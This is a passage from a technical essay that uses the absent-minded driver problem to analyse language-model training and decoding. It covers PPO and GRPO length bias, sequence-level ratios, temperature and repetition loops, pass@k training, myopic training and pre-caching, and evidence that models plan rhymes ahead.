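| CONTINUE, CONTINUE | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated payoff | | | 1 | 1.75 |

The first-order weights still count runs that continue once and then stop, which a policy that always continues can't produce.

The prediction is much better for smaller changes. The surrogate overstates the new payoff by 3(p − 1/2)², which is 0.75 at p = 1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.6, where it predicts 1.35 and the actual payoff is 1.32. Beyond p = 5/6, the new policy is worse than the old one, even though the surrogate keeps rising. As *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the surrogate and the true objective have the same value and gradient at the old policy, which justifies maximising the surrogate only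 in a small region around that policy.

PPO keeps the new policy close to the old one by clipping the ratio of their action probabilities. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of CONTINUE from 0.5 to 0.6 can increase the objective, but raising it above 0.6 does not increase the objective further.

Long responses make the problem worse, with or without repeated inputs. The two-call example has one pair of calls whose changes can interact, but a response of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 such pairs. If a new policy makes each of those tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, while the first-order weight is only 11. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the classical limits on the surrogate's error grow with the square of the length, so those limits guarantee nothing for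 long tasks. The researchers propose leaving out any response in which the two policies differ too much. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that small changes to each token's probability can add up to a large change in which contexts the model reaches, and that limits on single tokens don't prevent this.

Zheng and colleagues tested the approximation on a model with 30 billion parameters and 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities even for the same weights. When they used each batch for one update, the plain policy gradient with a correction for this difference worked best, and training soon collapsed without the correction. When they used larger batches for several updates each, training needed clipping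 to stay stable. It also needed a way of keeping the same parts of the network active, because this model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Zheng and colleagues also mention systems in which one version of the weights begins a response and a later version finishes it. A change to the weights then affects this visit and later ones but not earlier ones, as the driver assumed when he calculated 4/9. But training doesn't perform that calculation, because the updates still use the score of the whole run.

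### Dividing by length

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, uses no value model. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the result as its advantage. The original version then divides each response's total by its number of tokens.

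Liu and colleagues show that that last division, by length, biases the update, because the policy gradient contains a plain sum over tokens. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. Training also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, so it favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones.

The effect on the driver can be calculated exactly. In the two-call example, a run that stops at once has length 1 and the others have length 2. With a baseline b, and leaving out the common factor p(1 − p), the expected update is

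2 − 3p + b/2,

which is zero at p = 2/3 + b/6. GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which is close to V(p) when the group is large. Substituting 4p − 3p² for b gives

3p² + 2p − 4 = 0, so p = (√13 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.869.

This policy has a planning value of about 1.211, compared with 4/3 for the best plan. The standard deviation doesn't affect the result, because in a large group it multiplies every update by the same positive number. Without the division by length, the baseline drops out and p stays at 2/3.

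The policy moves towards continuing because runs that stop at once score below average and, being short, count in full, while two-call runs count half. At the new resting point, 75% of runs continue twice and earn 1, compared with 44% under the best plan. Long runs with a below-average reward have become more common, as one would expect from Liu and colleagues' argument.

A baseline normally has no effect on the expected update, but here it determines the resting point. With no baseline, the division by length would leave p at 2/3, but only because stopping at once pays 0. Adding 1 to all three payoffs would move the resting point to 1/2, even though it raises every plan's expected reward equally. The update therefore isn't following the gradient of expected reward, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every payoff.

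Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. In their larger experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that adding the division by length left training stable but lowered performance.

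Removing the divisions, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation automatically adjusts the step size. With many prompts, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. If the model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the harder problem gets about 3.6 times as much weight.

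DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). In a large group this total is nearly constant, so every token has the same weight and the driver's resting point returns to 2/3.

Dividing by length resembles path belief, which also counts each run once and splits it equally among its visits. Both methods give the first call a total weight of 1 − p/2, but a causal driver with path beliefs settles at about 0.743, compared with about 0.869 for division by length. The results differ because the driver applies the same weight to both actions at the first intersection. With division by length, the weight depends on the action, since STOP produces a short run that counts in full and CONTINUE produces a longer one that counts half.

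The resting point moves this far only because the best plan is random. If the input includes the call number, the policy approaches continuing on the first call and stopping on the second, which earns the full payoff of 4, even with the division by length. Every other run scores below that, and dividing by length changes the size of a penalty without turning it into a reward. In ordinary generation, with full context and a fixed score for each response, the bias may therefore matter mainly for what the model learns before it reaches the best policy, and real training usually stops well before that point.

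### Token-level and sequence-level objectives

GRPO rewards the whole response but calculates and clips ratios for single tokens. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", and that single-token ratios add noise that builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole response and keeps or clips the response as a unit. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model more efficiently than GRPO did, although it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens.

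GSPO, however, replaces the exact ratio between the two policies with the geometric mean of the token ratios, which for T tokens is the exact ratio raised to the power 1/T. For a two-call run with an exact ratio of 4, the GSPO ratio is 2. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the correction therefore gets weaker as responses get longer, even when the two policies differ by the same amount overall.

The exponent also puts a factor of 1/T into GSPO's gradient. When the new and old policies are equal, all the ratios are 1, and Zheng and colleagues' gradient formulas for GSPO and GRPO become identical. In the two-call example, GSPO would therefore also settle at 0.869, so moving from tokens to sequences doesn't by itself make the update follow the planning value.

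Five months later, the same team at Alibaba defended token-level objectives in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. According to the paper's derivation, a token-level objective is a sound way to improve a reward for the whole response as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. The identity supports this. At the old policy, the one-off effects of the tokens add up to the slope of the planning value, so the mismatch of units matters only once the policy has moved.

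Once the policy has moved, each of these ratios has a drawback. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the token ratio as biased but steady, the exact sequence ratio as unbiased but very noisy, and GSPO's ratio as less noisy than the exact one but still biased. It proposes a ratio that accumulates from token to token, and shows that this is unbiased and less noisy than the full-sequence ratio. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio for the whole response hides differences between its tokens, and combines the token and sequence levels.

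GSPO's success may come mostly from clipping rather than from its sequence-level ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using a close variant of GSPO, with and without the sequence-level ratios, and clipped whole responses in the same way both times. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which the paper calls preliminary evidence for this explanation. The result fits the driver's case, where the surrogate is accurate near the old policy and misleading far from it.

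## Random sampling and what it is worth

In the two-call example, training can produce a model that gives CONTINUE a probability of 2/3, but the program that runs the model determines how that probability becomes an answer. The program can sample with that probability, sample with an altered one, or always take the more likely answer. The payoff depends heavily on the method because both calls have the same input.

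### Randomising once or at every visit

The driver can use a coin in two ways. He can toss it once in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always drive on", then follow that rule for the whole trip. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a random choice among deterministic policies made before the run starts. Or he can toss the coin afresh at each intersection, which is a behavioural strategy.

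Tossing a coin helps the driver only if he tosses it afresh at each intersection. If he tosses a fair coin once, in the bar, to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff is 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. Weighting the coin can't raise this above 1 because, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of unrandomised policies, so it can't beat the best of them. If he tosses the fair coin afresh at each intersection, his expected payoff is 1.25.

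Ordinary token sampling is a behavioural strategy, since the program makes an independent draw for every token. If the program instead made one draw before the run and reused it at both calls, the two answers would always be the same. A model with p = 2/3 would then get a payoff of 1 in two-thirds of runs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2/3, compared with 4/3 under independent draws.

### When fresh randomness can help

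Isbell proved in 1957 that without absentmindedness, some unrandomised policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. Take one information set and hold the policy fixed everywhere else. Each run visits the set at most once, so its probability contains at most one of the action probabilities there. The expected payoff therefore has the form

c + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …,

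where b₁, b₂ and so on are the probabilities of the actions at that set, and c and the g's don't depend on them. Moving all the probability to the action with the largest g can't lower the payoff. Doing this at each information set in turn removes all the randomness without a loss at any step.

With absentmindedness, a run's probability can contain a product such as p(1 − p), and the argument fails. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomness can then be strictly better. They pick a path that takes two different actions at the same information set, and set the payoff to 1 at the end of that path and 0 everywhere else. Any policy that gives every action some probability sometimes reaches the payoff of 1, which a deterministic policy can never do.

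Randomising is not always worthwhile in problems with absentmindedness. If the driver's payoffs for home and the motel changed places, his expected payoff would be p + 3p², and he should always drive on.

Ordinary generation, with full context and a separate score for each response, involves no absentmindedness. Some fixed rule from contexts to tokens is therefore at least as good as any sampling, although a given network may be unable to express it. Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily follow that rule, because it takes the most likely token, while the rule in Isbell's argument takes the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a model opens a proof with method A 60% of the time and with method B 40% of the time. Proofs that open with A succeed 30% of the time, and those that open with B succeed 90% of the time. Sampling the opening then succeeds 54% of the time. Always choosing B would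 succeed 90% of the time, but greedy decoding always chooses A and succeeds only 30% of the time.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding.

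Suppose a model in the two-call example has p = 2/3, STOP and CONTINUE are single tokens, and no other token has any probability. At temperature 0.5, the program squares 2/3 and 1/3 to get 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The expected payoff is then 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.64 = 1.28. The other rows follow from the same formula and Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs.

| Decoding | Probability of CONTINUE | Expected payoff |
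|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Temperature 1, as trained | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.586 | 1.31 |
| Very high temperature | close to 1/2 | close to 1.25 |

Greedy decoding does worse here than ignoring the model and tossing a fair coin. Every row uses the same weights, so a developer can lose reward just by deploying at a different temperature from the one used in training. A developer who wants to deploy at a temperature of 0.5 could also train at 0.5. The best underlying probability would then be 0.586, which the lower temperature raises to 2/3.

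### Repetition loops

Low temperatures also cause trouble in ordinary generation, where Isbell's result implies that randomness isn't needed. Reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same passage. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from two years of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times.

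All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, and a related 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

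They reproduced the problem with small models trained on walks through a graph. Each walk goes from a start point to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training walks, the next step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The right path is hard to learn, so a model may spread the 0.7 evenly over all five paths, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most likely action, so the model does it every time under greedy decoding.

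If the model received only its current location, it would be fully absentminded, as in the example of the short sliding window that repeats "left right". With sampling, the model would leave the junction by one of the paths on 70% of visits. Pipis and colleagues' trained networks still looped, even though they received the whole walk so far. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, but the average response had 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Sampling got the model out of loops but did not correct the probabilities it had learned.

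When the training walks chose among the five paths at random on every return, greedy decoding reached the goal 44% of the time and sampling about 99%. In a variant of the experiment, the training walks favoured paths not yet visited, and greedy decoding reached the goal every time without repeating a path. The context had contained the record of earlier visits in both cases, but the record did not help predict the random choices in the original walks. Once the model learned to use the record, it no longer needed randomness to vary its choices, just as adding a call number removed that need in the two-call example.

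The comparison with the driver is also weak because his continue probability is the same at every intersection, while a model's chance of repeating itself can grow with each repetition, because the repeated text is in its context. If a model had a constant 5% chance of leaving a loop on each pass, it would still be looping after 50 passes only about 8% of the time. If that chance started at 5% and halved on every pass, about 90% of runs would never leave the loop. These figures are illustrative, but Pipis and colleagues did find that models' confidence in continuing a loop rises as the loop goes on.

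Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 62% of them, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1. Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship between looping and model size overall, but within one family the rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, in line with the earlier study.

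They also compared the network's internal activations at the same word in successive repetitions. Deep into a loop, these became almost identical. The inputs still differed, so the model wasn't strictly absentminded, but it processed them in nearly the same way. This can affect the next choice in much the same way as being unable to tell the visits apart.

### Two attempts at one prompt

Randomness can also be useful when nothing is forgotten within a response. Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, which can't communicate during the day. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same content and the developer learns little. If each phone randomises, the developer can compare different recommendations.

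Suppose a program samples a model twice on one prompt, and the pair earns 1 if either answer is right. Exactly one of two answers is correct, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the model can't tell which. Because the two attempts share a payoff, they belong to one run, and the same input occurs twice in it. If the model answers A with probability q, both attempts miss A with probability (1 − q)² and both miss B with probability q². The expected score is therefore

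1 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q² = 0.76 − (q − 0.6)²,

which is highest at q = 0.6. For a single attempt, the best policy would be always to answer A.

| Policy | Average score of one attempt | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, as under greedy decoding | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| A with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One attempt A, the other B | 0.50 | 1 |

The best policy becomes more random as the number of attempts grows. With k attempts, the best odds of A to B are 1.5^(1/(k − 1)), the same as sampling the 60–40 policy at temperature k − 1. With three attempts, the best probability of A is about 0.55.

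Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study the same structure with chances of 0.75 and 0.25. They find that the best policy is deterministic for one draw and random for two or more. But if the rewards are fixed and known, always choosing the best action remains optimal for any number of draws. They take this to explain why agents explore, since an agent has a reason to vary its actions when it gets several tries and doesn't know which action is best.

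### Training for the best of several attempts

Researchers often measure a model's performance by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this measure lenient but useful for difficult problems that allow repeated attempts. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), before any of the training under study, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 19% of test problems with one sample and 63% with 32. Greedy decoding would normally produce the same response all 32 times, so the extra attempts would not help.

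Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train models directly for pass@k. Their method changes the rewards within a group of samples so that a wrong answer can earn credit. In the simplest case, with two samples and k = 2, both samples receive a reward of 1 if either is correct. Each sample thus receives the pair's score, just as both calls in the two-call example receive the run's score.

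In their results, the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, rises when several attempts are allowed and falls when only one is.

| Model | Trained for | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |

Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training can improve both measures.

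Training for pass@k can lower average pass@1 when prompts share weights. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that if a model solves a prompt with probability s, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For that prompt, the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of pass@1, so both point in the same direction. But the factor is larger for prompts the model rarely solves, so pass@k training gives them more influence over the shared weights. An update that helps one of these hard prompts can hurt an easy one.

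The case of A and B can be read this way. Suppose A is correct for 60% of prompts and B for the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. If it answers A with probability 0.8, it solves the first kind 80% of the time and the second 20%. For k = 2 the factors are 0.4 and 1.6, so the slope of pass@2 with respect to the probability of A is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.6 = −0.4.

The slope of pass@1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training for one attempt raises the probability of A, while training for two lowers it. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would answer both correctly, and the two objectives would no longer conflict.

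### Coordinating random choices

Independent attempts at the A-or-B prompt can't score more than 0.76, because they sometimes give the same answer. Labelling the attempts 1 and 2 would let the model answer A on one and B on the other. A program can also coordinate the attempts through their random draws, without changing the model's input.

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) extends the picture of a dart thrown at a line from single tokens to whole responses, so that one point between 0 and 1 determines the entire text. The program picks a random point for the first response and spaces the points for the others evenly from there, wrapping round at the end of the line. Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere, so each response still follows the model's distribution, but the responses are less likely to coincide.

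For two attempts, their rule puts the points a third of the line apart. If the model answers A with probability 0.6, the two answers differ two-thirds of the time, and the pair scores about 0.85. If the points were half the line apart and A had probability 0.5, the answers would always differ and the pair would score 1. The spacing matters as much as the shared random number, because if both attempts used the same point, they would always agree, and the 60–40 policy would score only 0.52.

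Vilnis and colleagues found that their method more than halved the standard deviation of estimates of translation quality. *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to school mathematics problems, combining several samples into one answer, and accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

Sometimes the choices need to agree instead. Forgetful Bob loses if his two moves differ, but he also needs to be unpredictable because his opponent, Alice, is trying to outguess him. If he draws independently for each move, he can't guarantee winning more than a quarter of the time. If he draws once and uses the result for both moves, he wins half the time whatever Alice does. Fox and colleagues represent such a mixed strategy by adding one random variable that the player can observe at every decision. Isbell's result doesn't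 rule out this benefit, because it concerns a decision-maker without an opponent.

A language model can get the same benefit by writing a random choice into its context. For example, it can use its reasoning to pick a secret word for a guessing game. If the system keeps that reasoning, the model's later answers can all refer to the same word; otherwise, each answer may fit a different word.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the randomness at the beginning by training models with a random string before each example. Changing the string then varied the output, even under greedy decoding. On small artificial tasks that required planning ahead, this worked about as well as temperature sampling, and sometimes better. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a network to fix one plan first than to compute token probabilities averaged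 over many plans.

A model can also generate the string itself. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) asked five models to choose between options with stated probabilities. The models did this badly when they answered directly, but much better when the prompt told them to write a random string first and calculate the choice from it. On an uneven two-way choice, their scores on a measure of mismatch with the target fell from 0.070–0.117 to 0.0015–0.013. GPT-4o's score when answering directly, 0.117, is what a model would get by always giving the likelier option when the target is 70–30. On a fair coin toss, four models improved and one got slightly worse.

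In the two-call example, a model could use this method to continue with probability 2/3 by adding up numerical codes for the characters in its string and answering STOP only if the total is divisible by three. This works as long as the program samples a new string on each call and deletes it afterwards. Under greedy decoding, both calls would produce the same string and the same answer, so the payoff would be at most 1. If the program kept the first string in the context, that string would serve as a call number, and the model would no longer need to randomise.

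## Shared weights when positions can be told apart

In ordinary generation, every step of a run has its own input, so the same weights can give different probabilities at different steps. If the weights could express any policy, the best plan for the whole response would also make the best choice at every token it reaches. Suppose instead that the best plan chose token a at some prefix it reaches, where token b would lead to a higher expected reward. Switching to b there and changing nothing else would raise the plan's value, so the original plan couldn't have been the best.

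A real network may be unable to change one choice without changing others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts are possible, far more than the number of weights in any network. A change that raises the probability of b at one prefix will usually alter probabilities at many others, so the best plan the network can express may contain choices that look wrong when considered individually.

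### A limited difference between two calls

When the program in the two-call example adds the call number to the input, the expected payoff is p₁(4 − 3p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of CONTINUE on the first and second calls. The maximum of 4 requires p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. Suppose, however, that the call number has only a limited effect on the network's output. Let the log-odds of CONTINUE, ln(p/(1 − p)), be θ on the first call and θ − c on the second. Training can adjust θ but not c, which measures the size of that effect.

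When c = 0, the call number has no effect, so the problem is the same as the absent-minded driver's. As c grows, the best attainable payoff approaches 4. The example is invented, and its figures use Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs and assume answers are sampled at temperature 1.

| c | Best θ | CONTINUE on call 1 | CONTINUE on call 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
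| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 5.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.95 |

When c = 2, CONTINUE is worth 3.02 on the first call and STOP is worth 0. On the second call, STOP is worth 4 and CONTINUE is worth 1. Judged one call at a time, the model should always continue on the first and always stop on the second. Changing only the first call to always continue would raise the expected payoff from 2.36 to 3.02, and changing only the second to always stop would raise it to 3.13.

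No value of θ achieves either change, because raising θ makes CONTINUE more likely on both calls and lowering it makes STOP more likely on both. Near θ = 1.28, a small increase in θ raises the expected payoff by 0.52 per unit through the first call and lowers it by 0.52 per unit through the second. These effects cancel, so the policy gradient is zero.

This policy is planning-optimal among those the network can express but, unlike the driver's best plan, it isn't action-optimal at either call. The model has lost no information and its input includes the call number, so the conflict between plan and action comes entirely from the limit on what the weights can express.

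Greedy decoding also raises the payoff here, whereas with identical inputs it cut the best policy's payoff from 4/3 to 1. With c = 2 and θ = 1.28, CONTINUE is the more likely answer on the first call and STOP on the second, so greedy decoding gets the full payoff of 4. A temperature of 0.5 doubles both log-odds, just as doubling θ and c would, and raises the payoff to 3.18.

If training could also change c, it would increase c, because the payoff at this point rises by 0.52 per unit of c. The conflict lasts only while something keeps c small, such as a small network, a penalty on large weights, too little training, or competing demands from other prompts. The repetition loops that Duan and colleagues studied may be an example, since nearly identical internal activations would leave little difference between the network's choices.

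### What earlier positions compute for later ones

So far, one step has affected another only through the text or the weights they share. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later steps can also reuse the computation of earlier ones. The network processes text in layers and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position at every layer. An operation called attention lets the computation at each position use the hidden states of earlier positions.

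Hidden states add no information, because the text and the weights determine them completely, so they don't affect the argument for perfect recall. But each position has only a fixed number of layers, and attention lets it use results already computed at earlier positions.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". Interpretability studies suggest that a model starts retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears. The next word is almost certainly "is", and predicting it doesn't require the location, but predicting a later word might.

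Most training teaches a model to predict existing text, and the loss at each position is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how this also trains earlier positions to help later ones. Imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j. All the copies are in fact equal, so the gradient for the shared weights is the sum

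∇ℓ = sum over i of [sum over j ≥ i of the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ].

The terms with j = i improve each position's computation for its own prediction, and the terms with j > i change that computation to improve later predictions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second.

These terms don't show how much preparation takes place. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a hidden state contains information about later tokens. In pre-caching, a position computes something irrelevant to its own prediction because later positions will use it. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the present prediction are also the ones later positions need, so the network prepares for later tokens without making the present prediction worse.

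### Training each position only for itself

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues define a myopic model, in which each position computes only what helps its own prediction. With shared weights, θ̃ is myopic if θ = θ̃ minimises

sum over i of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

The last argument of ℓᵢ is the weights used at position i, and the others are the weights used at earlier positions. A model with weights θ̃ is myopic if, with the earlier arguments held at θ̃, no other choice of last argument would lower the sum of ℓᵢ over all positions. Minimising ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) instead wouldn't give a myopic model, because it would also train earlier positions to help position i.

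This closely resembles the test for one-off deviations, which also holds the other visits fixed while the present one changes. But the one-off test includes the payoff of the whole run, whereas a myopic evaluation includes only the loss at the current position. On the first call of the two-call example with c = 2, a one-off choice of CONTINUE is worth 3.02 more than STOP. A myopic evaluation would give both answers zero, since neither produces a reward on that call.

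Myopic training removes the terms with j > i by blocking the gradient from a later loss to earlier hidden states. Later positions can still read those states, but training doesn't adjust the states for that purpose. Wu and colleagues prove that this method finds a myopic solution under conditions such as a strongly convex loss, which large networks don't satisfy. They call the increase in loss from the best ordinary model to the myopic solution the myopia gap.

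The first test of the method was an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number x and the result of a coin toss. The toss sets the correct output to x with probability 1 − p, and to the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers with probability p. The efficient solution is for each position to calculate the sine for its own number in the first layer, so that a later position can add up ten finished results. The position that calculates a sine never needs it for its own output. Otherwise, a position has to calculate all ten sines at once.

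The table gives the loss divided by p. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The myopic networks did little or no better than always outputting zero. In the ordinary networks, Wu and colleagues found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as the efficient solution requires. With p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the network had learned to calculate it anyway.

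The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't read earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. The myopic network did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to use, but soon fell behind.

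A further test measured how much present accuracy the ordinary network loses by preparing for later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another network to concentrate on its own predictions while reading hidden states supplied by the ordinary one. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so preparation reduced present accuracy very little. Both results favour the breadcrumbs explanation.

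They then continued training existing models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. The forum post had already described the same trend in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gave no figures. Even the largest of these models are small by current standards, and sequences of 64 tokens give a model little opportunity to benefit from preparation, so the gap could be quite different in today's models.

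### Features that spread through shared weights

A feature that doesn't help predict the next token might also appear for a reason unrelated to preparation. If a feature helps with predictions at position 40, training strengthens the weights that compute it. The same weights operate at position 10, so the feature may appear there too, even if no later position reads it from position 10. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

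The gradient for any position and layer can be split into three parts. The direct part comes from the next prediction, the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the hidden state at that position and layer, and the shared part doesn't pass through that hidden state. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. Using one set of weights before a chosen position and another set after it removes the shared part.

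One test begins with a stretch of random tokens. The second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the letter A in the first half. Recording that the previous token was A doesn't help during the random stretch, but it is essential later. Networks with neither pre-caching nor shared weights represented this feature worst, and restoring either one improved the representation. But networks without pre-caching never learned the whole task, even with shared weights, because it requires two stages of attention to work together.

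Rofin and colleagues also trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. They measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the network's representation of these squares. The 95% confidence intervals were −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct part, 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part, so shared weights probably contributed more than preparation for later moves.

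With very small language models trained on children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This 0.76 gap is about six times the GPT-2 gap, although the models were smaller and the text simpler. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine how much pre-caching matters, and Wu and colleagues had described it as a property of both the architecture and the data. Most grammatical features were equally clear in both kinds of model, so those features don't explain the myopic models' higher loss.

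Rofin and colleagues looked at which features in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 help to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. If this ability came mainly from pre-caching, these features should mostly affect later predictions. Instead, they tended to mostly affect the next prediction, which again favours breadcrumbs.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have also looked for cases where a model represents a particular future word and chooses its next words to lead up to it. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found components representing "rabbit" already present in the hidden states at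 the end of the first line. When they suppressed these components, the model ended the second line with "habit" more often and changed the earlier words to match, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single token. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". For most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

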